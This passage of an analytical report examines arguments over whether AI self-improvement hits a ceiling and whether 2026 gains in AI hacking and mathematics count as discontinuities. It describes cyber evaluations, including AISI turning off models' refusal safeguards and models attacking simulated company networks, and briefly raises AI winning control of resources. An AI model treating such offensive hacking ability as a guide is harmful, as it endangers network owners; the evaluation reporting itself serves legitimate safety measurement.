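While A is small compared with K, the factor in brackets is close to 1 and barely affects growth. As A approaches K, the factor shrinks towards zero and growth stops. Ability never rises above K, however short the rounds of improvement become, so this growth fails one of the two conditions in Ord's theorem.

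### A runaway that looks like a step

The table shows how many years ability takes to reach various levels with no ceiling, a high ceiling and a low ceiling.

| Level of ability | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.581 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.802 | 1.020 |
| 9 | 0.889 | 0.891 | 1.328 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.902 | never |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.995 | never |
| 900 | 0.999 | 1.008 | never |
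| infinity | 1.000 | never | never |

With a ceiling of 1,000, ability takes about 0.90 years to reach 10 and only about 39 more days to reach 900, three days after the curve without a ceiling becomes infinite. With a ceiling of 10, ability takes about 1.33 years to reach 9. The percentage growth rate peaks when ability is half the ceiling. At that moment, ability is growing fast enough to double in a day if the ceiling is 1,000, and in a little over three months if it is 10.

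On a chart that covers forty years and is 20 centimetres wide, the rise from 10 to 900 takes up about half a millimetre. The line is flat, then vertical, then flat again, which is the shape of a step jump. The same event can therefore be both a step and a runaway with a high ceiling, because "step" describes the shape of the rise and "runaway" describes its cause, with each gain bringing the next one sooner. One great discovery by human engineers could produce the same shape without any runaway. Yearly test results would look identical in the two cases, though daily ones might not.

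Ability rises more gradually when the ceiling is low. Going from a tenth of the ceiling to nine tenths takes sixteen months if the ceiling is 10, compared with five days if it is 1,000. The equation also assumes continuous improvement, but real self-improvement might happen in rounds, raising ability in a few large steps over months or years.

Early measurements are little help in estimating how high the ceiling is. Until ability reaches 100, the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 is less than two days behind the curve with no ceiling. Modis's logistic curves similarly look exponential at first.

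However, the height of the ceiling matters a lot. Suppose the best human experts would score 5 on this scale. A ceiling of 4 would keep AI below them, a ceiling of 10 would let it reach twice their score, and a ceiling of 1,000 would let it reach two hundred times their score. All three rule out infinite intelligence, but only the first rules out superhuman intelligence. Vinge would probably have counted a world with superhuman AI as a Singularity even if the AI then stopped improving.

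### What could set the ceiling

Ord lists six possible ceilings in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, roughly from the highest to the lowest:

- Intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game with unfair rules and might be unable to predict a chaotic system.
- Resources. The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
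- The type of hardware. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The type of algorithm. The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best program for the same computers.
- Training data. Much human skill depends on knowledge that nobody has put into words.
- The first system. Self-improvement may stall because of some limitation in the AI that started it.

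Writers who treat a future superintelligence as perfectly rational tacitly assume that only the first ceiling will matter. Ord thinks growth could stop well below it, so two intelligence explosions might end at different levels. Growth might stop because a system runs out of things to improve, or because it has become so large and complicated that further changes do as much harm as good.

Some of these ceilings could rise. If researchers replaced silicon or neural networks with something better, progress could resume after a pause, and a chart of AI ability would show two steps instead of one.

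### Chalmers's route to superintelligence

In 2010, Chalmers turned Good's argument for an intelligence explosion into a series of explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. People will eventually build AI.
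2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.

He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He also adds the condition "absent defeaters" to each premise, meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people should eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on how people first build AI, because some methods are hard to extend. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Similarly, a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Programs and learning algorithms, however, can nearly always be improved.

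The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But the returns might diminish. Chalmers considers a case in which a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continued forever, the total gain would be only about 21%.

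Chalmers points out that the thesis doesn't have to hold forever, only for enough generations to reach superintelligence (AI++), perhaps a hundred. A ceiling therefore defeats his argument only if it is lower than AI++. He accepts that physics sets limits, but thinks human brains are unlikely to be close to them. He also doesn't find it very plausible that humans are already as intelligent as anything can be, or that there is no easy path from minds like ours to better ones.

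Chalmers groups the obstacles into three kinds. One kind, structural obstacles, includes limits on intelligence, diminishing returns, a failure to get started, and designs that no small change can improve even though much better designs exist. Another kind, manifestation obstacles, consists of the defeaters, such as a nuclear war, a decision not to build such systems, or active prevention. Chalmers thinks a lack of willingness is the obstacle most likely to stop a singularity.

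The remaining kind of obstacle is a correlation obstacle. As a system improves the ability it uses to improve itself, the abilities people care about might not improve too. For example, it might keep getting better at programming without becoming wiser or better at science. Chalmers replies that it is enough if a large gain in the self-improving ability reliably produces a small gain in the other. That is plausible for science, where programming is already useful, but much less plausible for wisdom.

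### Whether intelligence has a maximum

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter 2012) discusses the first structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Hutter, an AI researcher, and his colleague Shane Legg define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They score an agent from 0 to 1 by averaging its expected performance over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes the best possible decision in every situation but would need infinite computing power. On this definition, intelligence has a maximum, which seems to make an explosion impossible.

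Games show what a maximum could mean. In noughts and crosses, a player who never makes a mistake cannot improve, however fast they think. Perfect play also exists in chess, but finding it by searching every possible line would take far too much computing, so programs can keep improving without reaching it. Hutter notes that one could choose a scale on which a perfect chess player's score is infinite, but he doesn't think reaching it would be a real explosion.

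The maximum could be just above the human level or far above it. If humans scored 0.9 out of 1, no machine could be very far beyond them, but if they scored 0.001, a machine could be incomprehensible to them and still be nowhere near the maximum. Hutter doubts that humans are close to the maximum, though he can't rule it out. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and he sees no good reason for the series to end with humans. One test he suggests is whether people could record a society of machine minds, replay it slowly and follow what was going on. If people were near the maximum, they could, because the machine minds would differ from them mainly in speed and information.

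Even small differences near the top could matter. Hutter compares this to a race decided by a split second, though he calls the analogy weak. If powerful AI systems competed with one another or with people, a slight advantage might be enough to win control of most resources.

Hutter is more sceptical about an explosion that uses a fixed amount of computing power. He thinks it implausible even with better algorithms, but gives little argument for this. Forethought's estimates of progress in AI software don't settle the question, because they allow for anything from linear to runaway growth.

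*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys a much longer list of limits. Some are physical, since the speed of light, quantum noise and gravity restrict how much a given amount of matter can compute. Others come from the problems themselves. Computers have solved draughts, so nobody can play it better than they do. Some mathematical problems are unsolvable at any level of intelligence, and for many others a better approximate answer may require more hardware instead of a cleverer method.

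Self-improvement also has its own difficulties. A system that becomes better at chess and worse at poker hasn't clearly improved, and nobody knows how to test for intelligence far above the tester's. Small errors could build up from one generation to the next. A system might also be too complicated for itself to understand, just as a squirrel can't understand its own brain. Yampolskiy describes a program that makes other programs faster and then works on its own code. It might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and after a few more attempts it would find nothing left to improve.

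Two of the theoretical arguments he reports are weaker than they look. One is that a program that can produce a more intelligent program must already have been that intelligent. But it is possible to build something with an ability you lack. The engineers who built Deep Blue, for example, could not play chess as well as it did.

The other is a proof by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney. If a program improves itself without any outside information, anyone can describe its millionth version by giving the original program and the number one million. The millionth version therefore contains only about 20 more bits of information than the first. The proof is sound, but it limits how much information the program contains, not how well it performs. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine perfect play, yet a computer needs an enormous amount of computation to get near it. A real AI system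 could also learn from experiments, and then the proof wouldn't apply.

Yampolskiy thinks today's systems are probably very far from the physical limits, so self-improvement that eventually stopped would still produce what people would regard as superintelligence.

### Thorstad's case for slow growth

Most of these limits are too high to determine what happens in the near future. Thorstad focuses on growth, asking why it should stay fast long enough to leave humans far behind. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he objects to the claim that it would then become many times more intelligent within a short time.

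Thorstad finds Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis weak, since it consists mainly of one comparison. Alan Turing was somewhat better at design than the average person, and he designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing much. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and that it confuses intelligence with a talent for design. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. These are good objections. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for a limited number of generations, but one example can't show that it holds even for ten.

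One of Thorstad's more general reasons for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty new drug approvals in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the research needed to sustain that pace rose eighteenfold.

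The chip figures are consistent with accelerating progress. Over those 43 years, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold, and each doubling took about 14% more research effort than the one before. If each doubling also doubled the number of artificial researchers a company could run, then after ten doublings it could run about a thousand times as many, while a doubling would take nearly four times as much research effort. Chips and AI would then improve faster and faster, even though ideas kept getting harder to find. This argument doesn't apply to drug research, because new drugs can't be used to discover other drugs.

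The comparison is too generous in some respects, because chip research needs laboratories and factories as well as thought, and doubling the number of transistors doesn't always double the useful work they do. But the comparison still shows that falling research productivity isn't enough to rule out a runaway. Ord adds that in the standard economic models, diminishing returns can slow growth without ever stopping it, so a true ceiling has to come from something else.

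Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. If 90% of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. The essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* applies similar reasoning to AI research. Automating half the tasks is roughly like doubling the number of researchers, and automating 90% is like having ten times as many. If AI did everything, its author guesses, the effect might be like having a hundred times as many. But the researchers would still have to share computers to test their ideas. The essay cites an estimate that staff account for only 18% of the cost of training a leading model, and hardware for most of the rest.

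A single process that resists improvement is enough to prevent infinite growth in AI ability, and probably enough to prevent an explosion within days. It is much weaker evidence against a large rise over several years, because even a tenfold speed-up would be enormous. A company that knew what was slowing its research would also put most of its effort into fixing it.

Thorstad also argues from the limits of hardware. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they use too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These are serious obstacles to making silicon chips much better, but they don't show that AI must stay near human level. The human brain is small and uses far less power than a data centre, which shows that matter can support human intelligence much more efficiently than today's computers do.

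He also argues that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on the best chips, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which few people would accept. The chess and Go figures are poor evidence for this, because they use the logarithmic Elo scale. Weather forecasting is a better example, because people who plan around the weather care how far ahead a forecast is reliable, and a thousand times more computing power doesn't make it reliable a thousand times further ahead.

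Thorstad makes a good case that growth will slow, but he doesn't estimate at what level. Someone could accept all his arguments and still expect AI to become considerably more capable than people. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* considers such an outcome, in which progress stalls at AI that is "merely" somewhat superhuman. It says the consequences would be profound but might fall well short of a singularity.

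### When growth will slow

People often answer forecasts of very capable AI by pointing out that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander agrees that every curve levels off, but argues that we can't predict from this when one will. United Nations forecasters have repeatedly and wrongly predicted that falling birth rates were about to stabilise, and energy forecasters have made the same mistake about the growth of solar power.

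Alexander's favourite example concerns METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time. METR had found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the same data and concluded that growth had already passed its midpoint, on 6 June 2025. According to Alexander, the next model released showed that they were wrong.

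The method helps to explain the failure. The Pennsylvania team chose the curve that minimised errors in the time horizon itself, whereas METR used its logarithm. A 20% error is 24 minutes for a model with a two-hour horizon but 48 seconds for one with a four-minute horizon. The latest few models therefore largely determined the shape of the sigmoid, and a curve that depends on so few points can easily show a bend that isn't there.

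Alexander is a little unfair to Ge and colleagues, who wrote that they were not trying to make a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are. They also made a more durable argument about what produced the growth. In their model, the basic abilities of language models follow one sigmoid, and the ability to reason step by step, which developers began to train directly in 2024, follows another that multiplies the first. Several staggered sigmoids can look like steady exponential growth until the last one levels off. Kurzweil describes the history of computing in much the same way, but he expects the next technology to arrive in time to keep the growth going, which Ge and colleagues do not think is guaranteed.

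The time-horizon scale is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They don't dispute the exponential trend, which continued to May 2026, but they found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A sudden jump within the 2-to-30-minute range might reflect only a small gain in ability.

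#### The 22% estimate

Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what causes it. For people who don't trust anyone's understanding of AI, he suggests Lindy's law, which holds that a process will typically continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Someone who comes across a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago should expect another eruption fairly soon. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, they are very unlikely to have arrived within an hour of the next eruption.

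The Astral Codex Ten essay dates the current trend in AI from 2019, which made it seven years old in May 2026. Alexander puts the chance that it will end within another two years at 22%. This assumes that people are equally likely to be looking at a trend at any point in its life. If the trend lasts nine years in total, the last two years are two ninths of its life, so the chance of being in them is 2/9, or 22%. By the same reasoning, the trend has a 50% chance of lasting at least seven more years and a 25% chance of lasting at least 21 more.

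More generally, Alexander assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a trend of age a lasts at least t more years is

(a / (a + t))^α

His figure requires α to be 1, which makes the median remaining life equal to the present age. But the average remaining life is then infinite, because a few trends last an extremely long time. If "on average" is read literally, the mean remaining life should equal the present age. This requires α to be 2, which raises the chance that the trend ends within two years to 40%. The result also depends on when the trend began.

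| Starting point | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years (α = 1) | The same with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% | 21% |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
| The start of rapid scaling, 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| The first reasoning model, September 2024 | 20 months | 55% | 79% |

The transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. All four starting points are defensible, and they give answers ranging from 11% to 79%. Choosing among them requires some knowledge of AI, and anyone who knows enough to choose probably also knows something about chips, electricity and investment that would improve the forecast.

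Lindy's law also works best for things that don't wear out, such as books and ideas, but part of the growth in AI comes from rising spending, which can't grow faster than the rest of the economy forever. The assumption that people come across trends at random moments is doubtful too, because they pay most attention when a trend is spectacular, which may be late in its life. The airspeed record, which appears in Alexander's essay, rose for decades as one type of engine replaced another, and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Just before it stopped, Lindy's law would have predicted decades of further progress.

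Alexander's list of failed forecasts has a similar weakness, because he chose cases in which people predicted a levelling-off too soon. Von Foerster's population formula would belong on a list of the opposite mistake. Finding out which mistake is more common would require a large sample of trends chosen without regard to how they ended.

None of this makes 22% too low. The law estimates how long a trend will last before growth either speeds up or slows down. If AI began to do most of the research on AI, the trend might end because progress had become much faster, and part of the 22% covers that possibility.

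A related objection is that language models will level off and further progress will need a new approach. In a follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander replies that this doesn't put more capable AI far in the future. The important question is how new the approach has to be. He lists earlier landmarks in 1967, 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024. The shrinking gaps are weak evidence that the next one will come soon, because such lists usually crowd together near the present, as Modis's milestones did. The list is better evidence that some of the necessary changes have been fairly small.

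Thorstad and Alexander both say that the other side has to prove its case. Both can be right, because they are talking about different claims. Thorstad asks for strong evidence from anyone who says that growth will accelerate until AI is many times more intelligent than people. Alexander asks for a reason from anyone who says that a trend already under way will stop before some particular level. A person who expects the present trend to continue for five years without accelerating doesn't need to provide the evidence Thorstad asks for.

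Knowing when growth will slow is also little help in predicting how far it will have gone. In the example with a ceiling of 1,000, someone who applied Lindy's law when ability reached 10 would expect growth to continue for about eleven more months. Growth levels off within six weeks, but by then ability has risen ninetyfold. Even at a steady rate of one doubling every seven months, METR's time horizon would increase nearly elevenfold if growth stopped after two years, and 4,096-fold if it stopped after seven, Alexander's middle estimate.

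## The sudden rises in hacking and mathematics in 2026

By November 2026, METR's newest measurements had cut its estimate of the doubling time from seven months to about 3.6, and AI ability in hacking and mathematics seemed to jump from one release to the next. Whether either jump was a discontinuity depends on how far it departed from earlier progress, and its significance depends partly on how often jumps of that size happen in technology.

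### Progress that arrives decades early

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) collects cases in which a technology jumped ahead of its past trend. For each measure, such as the longest bridge or the fastest message across the Atlantic, it calculates how many years early a new record came. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and is now 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the new record came 95 years early.

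AI Impacts calls a lead of 10 to 100 years over the earlier trend moderate and a longer one large. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was well enough established that the new record clearly breaks from it. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit weight of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was about 2,000 years ahead in the speed of sending a short message.

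Large discontinuities in technological progress are rare. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one, gathering about ninety suggestions and eventually examining 38 trends, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Twelve of the trends contained a large, robust discontinuity, and ten events produced all of them. The share among technologies in general must be lower, because these trends were not chosen at random. On average, a trend had about one chance in a thousand of a large, robust discontinuity in any given year. Neither of the two AI cases showed even a moderate discontinuity. One was the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the other was the success in image recognition of AlexNet, the neural network that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012.

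The result depends heavily on the choice of trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. A large discontinuity also does not necessarily lead to faster progress. Egypt's early pyramids were more than a thousand years ahead of the trend in the height of structures, but nobody built anything taller than the tallest of them for nearly four thousand years.

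Measuring jumps in years of progress also sets a very high standard in a field that is already moving fast. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, ten years of progress is 33 doublings, or about a ten-billion-fold increase. An AI system could transform an industry without coming close to a moderate discontinuity, since an advance that follows a steep trend can matter more than one that breaks from a shallow trend.

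### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as a leap in hacking ability. The company gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on finding flaws in software and, separately, on exploiting them, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index to measure exploitation. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

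Seven months is one seventeenth of a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. But the trend was only a little over a year old, so Mythos Preview had gained about 50% more than the whole trend would have predicted. Security teams that had planned for this level of ability in November 2026 had to face it in April.

In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Mowshowitz sees no break in the trend after allowing for the time that had passed and the model's greater size. He adds that being able to build larger models again was itself effectively a trend break. His account is compatible with Epoch AI's finding because it explains the lead that Epoch AI measured. If size was the cause, the next leap of this kind may have to wait until companies can afford another large increase in model size.

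Some of the early disagreement came from how people tested the models. Several people compared GPT-5.5 with an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. Others used tests on which both models already scored close to full marks. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* points out that such tests cannot separate a good model from an extremely good one. The gap became obvious when researchers released harder tests of exploitation.

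The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Greater AI ability may explain only part of this rise, because the organisations were also searching much harder, helped by up to $100 million of free use through Project Glasswing. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the improvement may lie mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter.

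### The Zero Energy network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking more directly, by having models attack simulated company networks that it calls ranges. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended range with a deliberately planted way in. AISI then built harder ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the hardest so far, which has stronger security and no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds the times and costs.

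| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. AISI had spent five months building the range and had expected it to last much longer.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. The network had automatic defences but no security staff watching or responding. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they effectively started with a foothold inside, though they had no passwords. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no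 real users, so there were fewer ways in but less to search. However, the models had no internet access, which made the task harder.

The test therefore doesn't show that either Astra model could get into a real company from outside unnoticed. But it shows a very large difference between those models and GPT-5.6 Sol, since AISI reports no such advantage for one model over another. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different instructions.

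AI Impacts' method cannot measure how large an advance this result was. Nobody had succeeded on Zero Energy before, so there was no earlier rate of progress to compare it with. AI Impacts excludes measures that rise from zero, because otherwise the first scooter of a new brand would count as infinitely many years of progress in scooters.

### All-or-nothing scores

A model fully succeeds on a range only if it completes the whole attack. This kind of score can jump even when the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, a model has the same chance p of succeeding at each, and one failure ends the attempt. The model's chance of completing the attack is then p³². The table shows six successive models, each four percentage points more reliable at a single step than the one before.

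| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 | Expected successes in 12 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 0.01 |
| 84% | 0.4% | 0.05 |
| 88% | 1.7% | 0.2 |
| 92% | 7% | 0.8 |
| 96% | 27% | 3.2 |
| 100% | 100% | 12 |

Someone who recorded only complete successes would probably see none from the first three models, perhaps one from the fourth, about three from the fifth and a perfect score from the sixth, even though the results for single steps would form a straight line.

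Something like this happened on The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best model's average rose from 16 completed steps to 22, a gain of 38%. Complete attacks rose from none to three in ten attempts.

The same effect could explain much of the Zero Energy result. If that network also took 32 steps, a model that succeeded at each step 91% of the time would complete about one attempt in twenty, and would be slightly more likely than not to fail twelve in a row. A model that succeeded at each step 99.8% of the time would have about an even chance of completing all eleven of eleven attempts. A gain of about nine percentage points per step would be enough to take a model from failing every attempt to completing every one. That would still be a great improvement, because the model would make about 45 times fewer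 mistakes.

However, real steps differ in difficulty, and one hard step can determine whether a model succeeds. AISI reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. If Zero Energy required that kind of research and Sol couldn't do it, the result reflects more the gain of one new ability than many small improvements in reliability. The published scores are consistent with both explanations.

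Tests with many separate tasks show a more gradual rise between the same two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the highest category, "Elite". Sol did no worse on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the categories may not reliably show how difficult the challenges are for AI. The scores roughly doubled or quadrupled, which is a big rise, but Sol could already solve some of the challenges and Astra still failed many.

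Comparing GPT-6 Astra with Sol also makes the jump look larger than it was. On another of Irregular's tests, which requires complete attacks, Sol succeeded 27% of the time and Astra 59%, a gain of 32 percentage points. But according to figures that Epoch AI collected, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had already reached 37% in June, before OpenAI released Sol, so the gain over the best earlier model was 22 points. AISI has not yet tested Anthropic's models on Zero Energy, so nobody knows whether Mythos 5 would have broken in months earlier.

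### Mathematics

The rise in mathematics was larger than the rise in hacking and took longer. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems with definite answers. The best AI score on Tier 4, its most difficult level, was about 5% in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no other AI had solved.

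That is a bigger rise than the invented one from 20% to 80%, but it took fourteen months instead of two, an average of 6.6 percentage points a month. The two scores alone don't show whether progress was steady in between. AI Impacts' method doesn't help either, because the series of scores begins only in July 2025. Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated, with only 2.4 points left to gain.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers at once on more than 370 open problems, all produced by a model it had not yet released. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the problems included some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Some mathematicians wondered whether there was any point in continuing their work. Others saw plenty left to do, since people may need months or years to understand the proofs.

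The sudden publication of the results is weak evidence of how quickly the model's ability rose, because a company that collects results and publishes them together makes even gradual progress look sudden. A monthly count of the open problems that AI had solved would be better evidence, especially if it recorded when the model found each proof.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

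A proof is the clearest example of an all-or-nothing score, because a conjecture stays open until someone proves it completely. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, after more than three centuries of failed attempts, human mathematical ability had not suddenly jumped. The Riemann proof is strong evidence that AI can now contribute to mathematics at the highest level, but weak evidence about when it became able to. The 370 problems are better evidence about the timing, because success on so many at once is hard to attribute to a lucky idea.

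Progress in hacking and mathematics is not typical of AI as a whole. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch AI's general index of ability rose by only four points, from 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 166 for GPT-6 Astra. Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the acceleration it could detect was concentrated in programming and mathematics. A computer can check the answers in both, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check.

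### METR's time horizons

METR's measurements come closer to a continuous record of this progress, though they mostly cover software tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the 3.6-month doubling time in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

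At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would have grown from one hour to about seven, and would have taken about thirteen more months to reach 27 hours. This thirteen-month lead is longer than the one Mythos Preview had in hacking, but it built up over twenty months and many releases, so it looks more like faster progress than a single jump. The comparison is approximate because METR changed the tasks.

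When a test's problems are about equally hard, growth at this rate can raise scores from near zero to near perfect without any break in the trend. The time horizon can grow fifteenfold in fourteen months, the time between the two FrontierMath scores. The leaps in hacking and mathematics are therefore compatible with fast, smooth growth in ability, though they don't prove it.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon between about 12 and 62 hours. The uneven part of the scale that Nguyen and Fithian found ends at 30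 minutes, so it shouldn't distort comparisons between horizons of many hours.

A more serious doubt is whether the tests resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons in real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean they lagged by only a year and a half. But Naam finds that OpenAI's horizons grew far more slowly than the extrapolated ones between June and October, so the gap was widening.

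### Whether the gains can be lost

If every AI company closed tomorrow, mathematicians could still use the Riemann proof, and the solved FrontierMath problems would stay solved. The ability to solve new ones is less secure, because it depends on access to a capable model.

Governments and companies can take that access away. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026). For nineteen days, customers who had relied on those models had to use weaker ones. A test of publicly available models would have shown a fall in ability during that time, even though the withdrawn models still existed and Anthropic still knew how to build them.

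Withdrawal becomes much harder once similar models are available for download. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to ten months behind the leading models in hacking. It found smaller gaps in later tests. With a lag of six to ten months, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027, and no government could then recall every copy. But AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the latest jumps.

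Hacking also differs from mathematics because it has an opponent. When a company fixes a flaw, attacks that relied on it stop working. If defenders used AI to fix flaws faster than attackers could find them, the same model would break into fewer networks each year without becoming less skilled. A high score on Zero Energy lasts only while it remains unchanged.

### Which of the six tests the rises meet

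Of the six tests, the 2026 results in hacking and mathematics clearly meet only irreversibility, and only for the mathematics already proved. Hacking ability will probably meet it too once open-weight models catch up. Several technology executives have nonetheless taken the events of 2026 as a sign that the singularity has begun.

Neither rise was clearly sudden, if sudden means taking days or weeks. Sol came out in July and GPT-6 Astra was setting records by September, so the change in hacking took up to about two months. Irregular's scores suggest that part of it had happened before then. The change might have taken only days inside OpenAI, but the public results can't show that.

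AI has surpassed the best humans in some mathematical work, since it proved the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had done in 167 years of trying. Superhuman intelligence requires surpassing them in nearly all intellectual work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own daily work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

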